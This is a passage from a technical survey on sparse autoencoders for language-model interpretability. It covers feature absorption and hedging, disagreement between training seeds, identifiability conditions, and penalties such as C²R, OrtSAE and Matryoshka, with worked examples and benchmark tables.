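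### Narrow dictionaries and correlated features

Absorption gets worse with width, but using a smaller dictionary creates a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents for its features, the reconstruction term rewards mixing correlated features into one latent.

In the 900/100 example, a single latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child component on 100 tokens, for a total squared error of 25. Tilting it to include about 0.05 units of the child for each unit of the parent lowers the error to about 22.4. The tilted latent is slightly wrong about the parent on 900 tokens, but it recovers more of the child on the other 100. In a toy model where the child was as strong as the parent and appeared with it a fifth of the time, the latent included about a quarter unit of the child for each unit of the parent.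 A stronger L1 penalty did not help there, because the tilted latent fires no more often than an untilted one.

Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. In the toy models where features were correlated but not hierarchical, hedging disappeared once the dictionary had a latent for each feature. With a parent and child feature, however, one latent produces hedging and two produce absorption, so no dictionary width recovers both features correctly.

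To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that lacked their own latents, those parts should move to the new latents. They did, far more in narrow dictionaries than in wide ones, but some movement remained even at 65,536 latents. For example, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took the most from an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute that links to them. Hedging and absorption therefore probably coexist in practical dictionaries, and nested designs such as Matryoshka SAEs partly trade absorption for more hedging.

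### Too few active latents

Having too few active latents can cause an SAE to mix features even when the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. With 11 active latents on average, the SAE recovered every feature. With only 5, it mixed correlated features throughout the dictionary, but its mean squared error of 2.73 was lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary built from the true features and also limited to 5.

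So the true dictionary scores worse on the measure that training minimizes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the true solution with a limit of 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved the SAE away from that solution. Raising the limit later did not fully repair a dictionary that had started with too low a limit. Setting the limit too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

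A standard way to compare SAEs is to plot reconstruction error against sparsity and treat the lowest curve as the best. At low sparsity limits, this method would lead researchers to reject a perfect dictionary.

Absorption helps a TopK dictionary only when it frees a place among the $k$ active latents that another feature can use. If $k$ were large enough to cover every feature on every token, the ideal and absorbed dictionaries would both reconstruct perfectly, and the TopK objective would not favor either. The 2024 paper by Chanin and colleagues showed absorption under BatchTopK in a toy experiment, but an average of 2.14 features were present at a time and the SAE could use only 2, so the low limit may have caused the absorption. The fall in absorption at higher numbers of active latents in SAEBench is consistent with this explanation. An L1 penalty is different because it penalizes activity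 even when there is room for all the features.

Choosing a better limit on active latents is hard because nobody knows how many features a language model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the latents' directions overlap on average, since latents that mix features have more similar directions. In the toy models, the overlap was lowest at the correct limit. In Gemma-2-2B, the limit suggested by this measure was also where a few latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. But their toy features were correlated without forming strict hierarchies, so recovering those features exactly at the correct limit does not show that absorption would also disappear.

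### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

All these diagnoses assume that a correct set of features exists and that the dictionary misses it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find such a set at any size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

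Researchers tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by adding latents from larger ones, mostly on GPT-2 Small. Adding latents that closely resembled existing ones usually made reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Adding latents with no close counterpart usually improved reconstruction. This suggests that the smaller dictionaries lacked some features entirely, so coarse categories did not explain all of their errors.

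One way to test whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are atomic is to train a second SAE on their directions. In one such test, a latent for "Einstein" split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which resembled latents in smaller dictionaries. So small dictionaries leave out some features, and large ones contain latents that combine simpler features.

Compound latents can form without any hierarchy. If three colours and three shapes occur in every combination, six latents are enough to describe them, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination and activate only that one. If colour and shape both have strength 1, this lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41, the same diagonal reduction as in absorption. A wider dictionary has room for more of these compound latents.

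Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They found that SAEs do not recover canonical units, but remain unsure whether the method is at fault or language models have no such units. If there is no canonical set, whether to have one latent for words starting with L or two is a matter of convenience. Absorption is harder to justify this way, because a latent for "starts with S, except in *short*" is not a finer or coarser version of a useful concept. A researcher who labels that latent from the examples on which it fires most strongly will also miss the exception.

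## Why retraining gives a different dictionary

If language models have no single correct set of features, two training runs may find different sets. Suppose some activations lie in a plane and spread evenly in all directions, and an SAE has four latents for that plane, with two active at a time. Latents that point north, east, south and west reconstruct every activation exactly, because a point to the north-east is some amount of north plus some amount of east. Rotating all four latents by the same angle gives an equally good reconstruction. An L1 penalty doesn't favor any rotation either, since the average strengths are the same, so the set the SAE learns depends on the seed.

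Retraining can give a different dictionary even when the two dictionaries' losses are not exactly equal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima of the SAE loss. Two runs that start from different parameters can settle in different minima with similar losses.

### Measuring agreement between runs

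Latents have no natural order, so researchers have to match them before comparing two dictionaries. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Nearest-cosine matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, and several latents can have the same partner. One-to-one assignment uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

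Song and colleagues average the similarities after one-to-one assignment. For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each, their score is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\big(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Other researchers count the latents whose partner passes a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter version. They match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and call a latent shared only if both matchings give the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7.

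The matching method makes little difference in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods matched almost the same latents. The choice of score matters much more. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only 50% of the latents pass the threshold.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of just over 45 degrees. That threshold is strict in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles, but lenient in a plane. In the compass example, the two most different dictionaries are 45 degrees apart, so every latent would count as matched. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked for such false matches by comparing when the paired latents fire, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The median correlation was 0.90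 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates, so most of their matches were real.

### Why the published figures differ

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Song and colleagues reported a PW-MCC of 0.80 and argued that high consistency is attainable. The studies used different scores and different SAEs, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

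| Study | Model | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder both match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder both match | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine, one-to-one | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Mean chance of a decoder match in another run | about 0.75 |
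| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |

Dictionary size also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on the same model and chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE. Their consistency of 0.80 is therefore closer to what a researcher can get by tuning for consistency than to what an arbitrary SAE would show.

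Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report a suggestion that the results differ because the experiments had different shares of dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result as Paulo and Belrose on GPT-2, where 0.3% of the latents in an L1 dictionary almost never reappeared, compared with 10% in a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity. The L1 dictionary explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

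The share of stable latents can differ widely even on the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. On the same layer, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that under 2% were shared in ordinary TopK SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook used the strict rule and twice as many latents, but fewer than 10% passed the threshold even on decoder directions alone. Training length can make this much difference. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as clearly stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

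Agreement also falls as the number of active latents rises. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256, although most latents in the last case rarely or never fired. Absorption decreases as more latents are active, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that it is not the main cause of seed dependence. Reducing absorption by allowing more active latents may therefore make a dictionary harder to reproduce.

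Common latents match across runs much better than rare ones, a difference that averages don't show. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the mean cosine was 0.96 for the latents that fired most often and 0.51 for the rarest. Most of these studies gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably makes the runs easier to match. Fully independent runs may agree less than the table suggests.

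Training more dictionaries continues to reveal new latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in another run fired on fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable concepts.

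### What identifiability theory guarantees

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to harmless differences such as the order of its latents. Song and colleagues show that TopK SAEs with $k$ active latents can be identifiable even when there are many more latents than dimensions. The main requirement, called the spark condition, is that two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never produce the same activation. This holds when every set of $2k$ latent directions is linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the weights are zero. If another weighted sum were zero, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation would give two codes for the same activation.

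A trained SAE meets the spark condition if it reconstructs its training data perfectly and every possible code with up to $k$ active latents occurs somewhere in those data. Real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, and their training data don't produce every such code. Checking the spark condition directly is also impractical because, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, computing the size of the smallest dependent set is NP-hard.

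The theorem also relies on a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes, where $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active. With 16 latents and 3 active, that is 940,800 codes. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number of codes has more than 360 digits. This much data is sufficient but not always necessary. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16 latents and 3 active on 50,000 artificial activations, and the learned directions had a mean cosine of 0.97 with the true ones.

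The SAE in that experiment had exactly as many latents as features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the similarity to the true directions was still 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs kept different ones, so low agreement between runs does not always mean the dictionaries have missed the features.

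Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the exact conditions with approximate ones. They prove that, with unlimited data, two runs learn nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes under conditions that include:

- a low reconstruction error on almost every activation;
- nearly orthogonal directions among the latents that are active on any two activations taken together;
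- enough variety in which latents occur together and how strongly.

The variety condition excludes hierarchies because it requires that, for each latent, two activations can share that latent and no other. In an ideal dictionary, two occurrences of "short" would always share the "starts with S" latent as well as the "short" latent. So when features form a hierarchy, the theorem does not cover the dictionary that researchers would most like to recover.

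Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents per token, they found a mean cosine of 0.81 between matched directions, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 0.40 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). On a typical token, roughly 23 of the 40 active latents were the same. Auditors look at which latents fire, so measuring only the agreement between directions overstates how reproducible a dictionary is in use.

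Allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63. An encoder that refines its code over several steps had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs tested on Pythia-160M, but its overlap was 0.38. On artificial data, the same design reached an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the encoder can represent the stable solution for real activations but that training fails to find it.

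### Unstable latents in shared subspaces

In the largest study of seed dependence, Gerasimov and colleagues examined what happens to latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 64 active latents. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the initialization differed. For each latent, they estimated the reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it.

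On average, a latent had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. Roughly 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The remaining 38% had an average probability of about 0.6.

Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling. A typical unstable latent had the automatic explanation "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a typical stable latent fired on phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

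To compare how much stable and unstable latents contribute, the team set some of each to zero and measured the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token loss. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking the unstable latents did much less damage on both measures, even though four of them together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Most of the reconstruction therefore comes from latents that reappear when the seed changes. This is less reassuring for audits, where a rare feature can matter a great deal while barely affecting the average loss.

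The unstable latents also occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads across, was 59–65% of the available 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. Part of this gap may come from the difference in set size, because there were about five times as many stable latents and a smaller set tends to fill a space less evenly.

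Comparing these regions across seeds gives stronger evidence. The team found the main directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary and used them to approximate the unstable latents in another. The approximation was accurate even though the individual latents did not match, so the runs had apparently divided the same region in different ways, as in the compass example.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic model to show that this mechanism is enough to produce instability. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time because those features violate the spark condition. With eight active features, the condition requires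 every set of 16 directions to be independent, but any three directions in a plane are dependent.

Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause. The effect of longer training is at least consistent with their account. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. If several ways of dividing a subspace have the same loss, training on more data doesn't favour any one of them.

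### Random transformers as a control

Researchers often judge latents by whether a language model can explain them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire.

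In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network's activations still preserve some of the structure of the real text it receives. Its latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

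Stability does distinguish a trained model from a randomly initialized one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, while explanation scores could remain high. Reappearance across seeds is therefore useful evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, but it doesn't prove that the latent is complete, because absorption can recur in every run.

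### Stabilizers that use statistics of the data

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, build each latent direction as a weighted average of fixed points that summarize the data. These points are usually the centres of k-means clusters in a large sample of activations. The constraint gives the dictionary information about the population of activations, which the reconstruction loss on a single activation doesn't provide. In the original experiments, it made dictionaries more similar across runs.

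Brzozowski and Chung trace this similarity to the starting point. All the runs began with the same cluster centres as their dictionary, so the distance between runs was zero before training. To test whether the constraint itself brings runs together, they trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the mean distance to the nearest latent in the other run (one minus the cosine) had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35. In ordinary TopK SAEs, it fell to about 0.17.

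They also removed the constraint but kept the shared starting point:

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 91% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed activations better. But the agreement between its runs is weak evidence that the data favour those latents, because the runs were close together throughout training.

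The distance measure can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Activations often have a large average component, and cluster centres inherit it, so they all point in roughly the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean activation and close to zero afterwards. Brzozowski and Chung tested one layer of one language model and one class of images, without searching over hyperparameters. The constraint might still help in other settings, but the original comparison could not establish that.

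Gerasimov and colleagues used another population statistic, the covariance of the activations, to give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. They did this because unstable latents contribute little under the ordinary loss. The reweighting reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

### Stabilizers that keep a single-example loss

Other methods restrict the possible solutions without comparing examples. *Enforcing Orderedness* trains progressively longer prefixes of the latent list to reconstruct each activation, which gives the latents a fixed order and leaves fewer equivalent arrangements. It still computes its reconstruction losses separately for each activation.

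Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead constrain the relation between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Suppose an activation is three times the direction $d$ of a single latent. To reconstruct it, the encoder vector $w$ must turn $3d$ into a strength of 3, which requires

$$w \cdot d = 1$$

if there are no biases. Standard training leaves this product free, and for many latents it ends up near zero. Aligned training fixes it at one for every latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and 20 active, this made TopK dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. It also nearly eliminated dead latents and required no extra runs. However, any decoder direction has an encoder vector that satisfies the constraint, so the method cannot settle which directions should divide up a plane. Its benefit probably comes from guiding training away from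 poor solutions.

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty that depends only on the squared size of the SAE's weights, not on any example. On Pythia-70M, the strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not test this directly by comparing the result with an unregularized SAE of that size.

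### Pooling several runs

Mutual Feature Regularization, which Jedryszek and Crook describe as a related approach, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to converge on similar features. Training two SAEs takes about twice as much compute as training one. Because the training rewards agreement between the SAEs, that agreement is weaker evidence about the model than agreement between SAEs trained independently.

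Gerasimov and colleagues train the dictionaries independently, then pool their latents. They discard near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more and rank the rest by how often they reappear. The top 16,384 become the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its SAEBench results were similar but mixed. Accuracy at detecting a concept with one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, while a score for removing a misleading attribute fell from 0.269 to 0.258. After the same brief training, a dictionary built from the least reproducible latents reconstructed activations worse than a randomly initialized SAE.

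Nearly all the compute goes into training the source SAEs. Pools of four or ten SAEs already produced dictionaries made up mostly of reproducible latents, but a pool of ten requires ten full training runs of a billion tokens each. The final tuning with the ordinary reconstruction objective also made some latents less reproducible again.

To identify stable latents with less compute, Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics from a single run, including how often a latent fires and how close its nearest neighbours in the dictionary are. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The task left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, which makes it easier than classifying a whole dictionary.

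Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor of a latent's stability, with latents in crowded regions being more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. One possible explanation they suggest is that crowded regions represent important concepts, to which every run devotes many latents.

The classifier still needs training labels from several runs, but only once. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance at first, because one of the statistics had a much wider range there. Rescaling the statistics for GPT-2 raised its ranking accuracy from 41% to 77% without additional training runs.

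## Penalties computed over a batch of examples

A training step processes thousands of activations together, so a loss can take into account how an SAE uses each latent across all of them. Whether this makes the latents more coherent depends on what the loss measures. SAEs trained with BatchTopK, which pools activations across the batch, still absorb features. A more recent penalty, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization), uses the batch to raise the loss when absorption occurs.

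### BatchTopK's shared budget

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the $Bk$ strongest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, whereas TopK keeps $k$ for each token. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80, and reconstruction was better than with TopK at the same average number of latents per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

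BatchTopK sets the total number of nonzero activations shared by the tokens in a batch, but its objective doesn't compare which latents different tokens use. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK is equivalent to applying a sparsity penalty with the same weight to every example in the batch, whereas TopK sets a separate weight for each example. In this equivalent model, the codes of different examples are independent.

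BatchTopK therefore still rewards absorption. In the earlier example, a parent of strength 1 appears alone on 900 tokens and with a child component of strength 0.5 on 100 more. Full absorption frees 100 activations, which BatchTopK can use on any token in the batch. A shared threshold can add to the incentive. If the threshold is 0.6, the ideal child latent, with a strength of only 0.5, never fires, while the absorbed one does because its strength is 1.118.

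### Sparsity over groups of examples

Penalties on how several examples jointly use a dictionary are older than SAEs. In *Group Sparse Coding*, Bengio, Pereira and colleagues (2009) described each image by about 3,200 small patches. Ordinary sparse coding picked a few dictionary entries for each patch separately, so an image could still use almost the whole dictionary. For a group $G$ of patches, they minimized

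$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in G}\Big\|x_i - \sum_j f_{ij}\,d_j\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\sum_{i \in G} f_{ij}^2},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the strength of entry $j$ on patch $i$ and $d_j$ is its direction. Because of the square root, an entry that the group already uses is cheap to use again. The first use at strength 1 adds 1 to the sum of norms, but the hundredth adds only $\sqrt{100} - \sqrt{99} \approx 0.05$. An L1 penalty charges 1 every time.

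The group penalty therefore keeps or drops an entry for all the patches in a group together. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an entry of length one matches what the other entries leave unexplained in four patches, with strength 0.6 in each. An L1 penalty sets all four strengths to zero, because 0.6 is below $\lambda$. The group penalty depends on their combined norm, which is 1.2, so it keeps the entry on all four patches at strength 0.1. The group lasso, a regression method from 2006, applies the same kind of penalty to groups of variables. *Learning under Latent Group Sparsity via Diffusion on Networks* (2025) notes that the group lasso requires the groups to be known in advance.

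Sharing a latent can also reduce reconstruction accuracy. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyzes this for a pair of activations that represent one concept in different modalities, such as image and text. If both have length one and their cosine similarity is $c$, separate latents reconstruct them exactly with a penalty of $2\lambda$. One shared latent halfway between them has an error of $1-c$ and a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{1+c}$. At $c = 0.8$, sharing has the lower total when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.30.

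Bengio and colleagues found that group penalties improved image classification when the dictionary had to be small, while L1 worked better with a large one. Each of their groups contained patches from one image or one class, which gives some reason to expect shared dictionary entries. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) also groups patches from the same image region. A batch of tokens from unrelated texts has no such structure, so a penalty on the batch needs another basis for grouping latents.

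### How C²R penalizes absorption

Jin and colleagues use the directions of the latents to make this decision. For each latent $i$, C²R finds the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar direction. Let $\rho_i$ be their cosine similarity, or zero if it is negative, and let $\|Z_i\|$ be the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared strengths over the batch. With $n$ latents in the dictionary, the penalty is

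$$L_{\mathrm{C^2R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\|\big).$$

The factor $\rho_i^2$ is zero for latents at right angles, which removes the penalty, and 0.81 for a pair with a cosine of 0.9, which keeps most of it. C²R multiplies this penalty by a chosen strength and adds it to the SAE's ordinary loss.

In the 900/100 example, if the child's latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the parent on the 100 shared tokens, the two norms add up to

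$$S(\alpha) = \sqrt{900 + 100(1-\alpha)^2} + \sqrt{100\alpha^2 + 25}.$$

The sum of the two latents' norms is 36.6 without absorption and 41.2 with full absorption, so this penalty is lower without absorption, whereas the L1 penalty is lower with it. Under full absorption, the parent's latent stops firing on 100 tokens but still fires on 900 others, so its norm falls by only 1.6, while the norm of the child's latent rises by 6.2.

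However, the minimum of $S$ is not at zero. It lies at

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{E_p/E_c}},$$

where $E_p$ is the sum of the parent's squared strengths on tokens where it occurs alone (here 900) and $E_c$ is the sum of the child component's squared strengths (here 25). That gives $\alpha = 1/7 \approx 0.14$, with $S = 36.4$. A little absorption lowers the parent's norm immediately, whereas the child's norm barely changes at first because the added component is at right angles to what the latent already carries. (This formula follows the derivation in the paper's appendix. The main text puts the 1 inside the square root.)

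Above this minimum, $S$ pushes absorption down. Jin and colleagues report that this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs, and that the exceptions already had little absorption. The median ratio $E_p/E_c$ was 81.56, which puts the minimum near 0.10. So the norms alone limit absorption without driving it to zero. They limit it less when the parent rarely occurs without the child. If the parent in the example occurred alone on only 25 tokens, the minimum would be at 0.5.

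The gate changes this calculation, because absorption also makes the two directions more alike:

| Share absorbed, $\alpha$ | Norm sum $S$ | Cosine | Gated penalty $\rho^2 S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 36.4 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 0.71 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.89 | 32.9 |

With the gate included, the ideal dictionary has the lowest penalty in this example. But the penalty is almost flat near $\alpha = 0$, so an L1 penalty can still leave some absorption. And if the true directions of the parent and child overlap, the gate is open even for the correct dictionary.

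The gradient of each term has two parts:

$$\nabla(\rho^2 S) = \rho^2\,\nabla S + S\,\nabla\rho^2.$$

The first part moves strength out of redundant latents and grows with their similarity. The second part pushes their directions apart and grows with how often and how strongly they fire. Jin and colleagues argue that this scaling protects new and rare latents, which a uniform push could drive away from useful directions before they settle.

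Small batches underestimate the norms of rare pairs, and the scaling also gives these pairs less correction. Jin and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing absorption across the 26 first letters, and found no sign that rarer letters had more of it. But even a rare letter such as Q begins many different words, so the test provides little evidence about parent features that appear only once in thousands of tokens.

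### Two alternatives that do not compare examples

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) computes its penalty from the latents' directions alone, without using activations. It takes the cosine between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's, squares it and averages the result over latents. In the 900/100 example, this value rises from 0 without absorption to 0.8 with full absorption. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalizes the overlap between all pairs of directions.

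Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether OrtSAE separates concepts that BatchTopK combines. They could rebuild the direction of a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" from two OrtSAE latents, one for the word itself and one for titles and royalty. This would be expected if the BatchTopK latent had absorbed the general royal concept.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the reconstruction task instead. The latents have a fixed order, and the first $m$ of them must reconstruct each activation on their own, for several values of $m$:

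$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

In their main experiment, the nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child's is not. Without absorption, the smallest dictionary misses only the child component on the 100 shared tokens, for a total squared error of 25. With full absorption, it misses the parent there too, and the error is 125. This increase of 100 outweighs the 38.2 by which absorption would reduce an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$.

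In a dictionary of 300 latents for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for the names but kept a general latent that still fired on "Lily".

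This argument depends on the parent being in a smaller dictionary than the child. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a similar result for a smallest dictionary of one latent, but must assume that this latent aligns with the parent. The small dictionaries also increase hedging, so Chanin and colleagues gave them less weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made hedging and absorption nearly cancel out. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each dictionary 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several benchmark scores and kept absorption low. But they showed that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

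### Measured effects

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. OrtSAE, Matryoshka and C²R were all built on BatchTopK. The table shows averages over five seeds at 100 active latents per token, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. Fidelity measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the language model's output distribution. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means as much damage as setting the activation to zero.

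| Method | Absorption | Fidelity | Mean cosine to nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.333 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.099 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.187 |

C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption without a measurable loss of fidelity. Its interval overlaps with OrtSAE's, so the difference between them is uncertain. Splitting barely changed, from 1.10 main latents per letter with BatchTopK to 1.04 with C²R, and those intervals also overlap. The low cosines of OrtSAE and C²R are weaker evidence of better features, since both methods directly penalize high cosines.

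Single runs in other settings gave a similar order on absorption, with one exception:

| Setting | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, a billion tokens | 0.215 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.0074 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 | 0.0032 |

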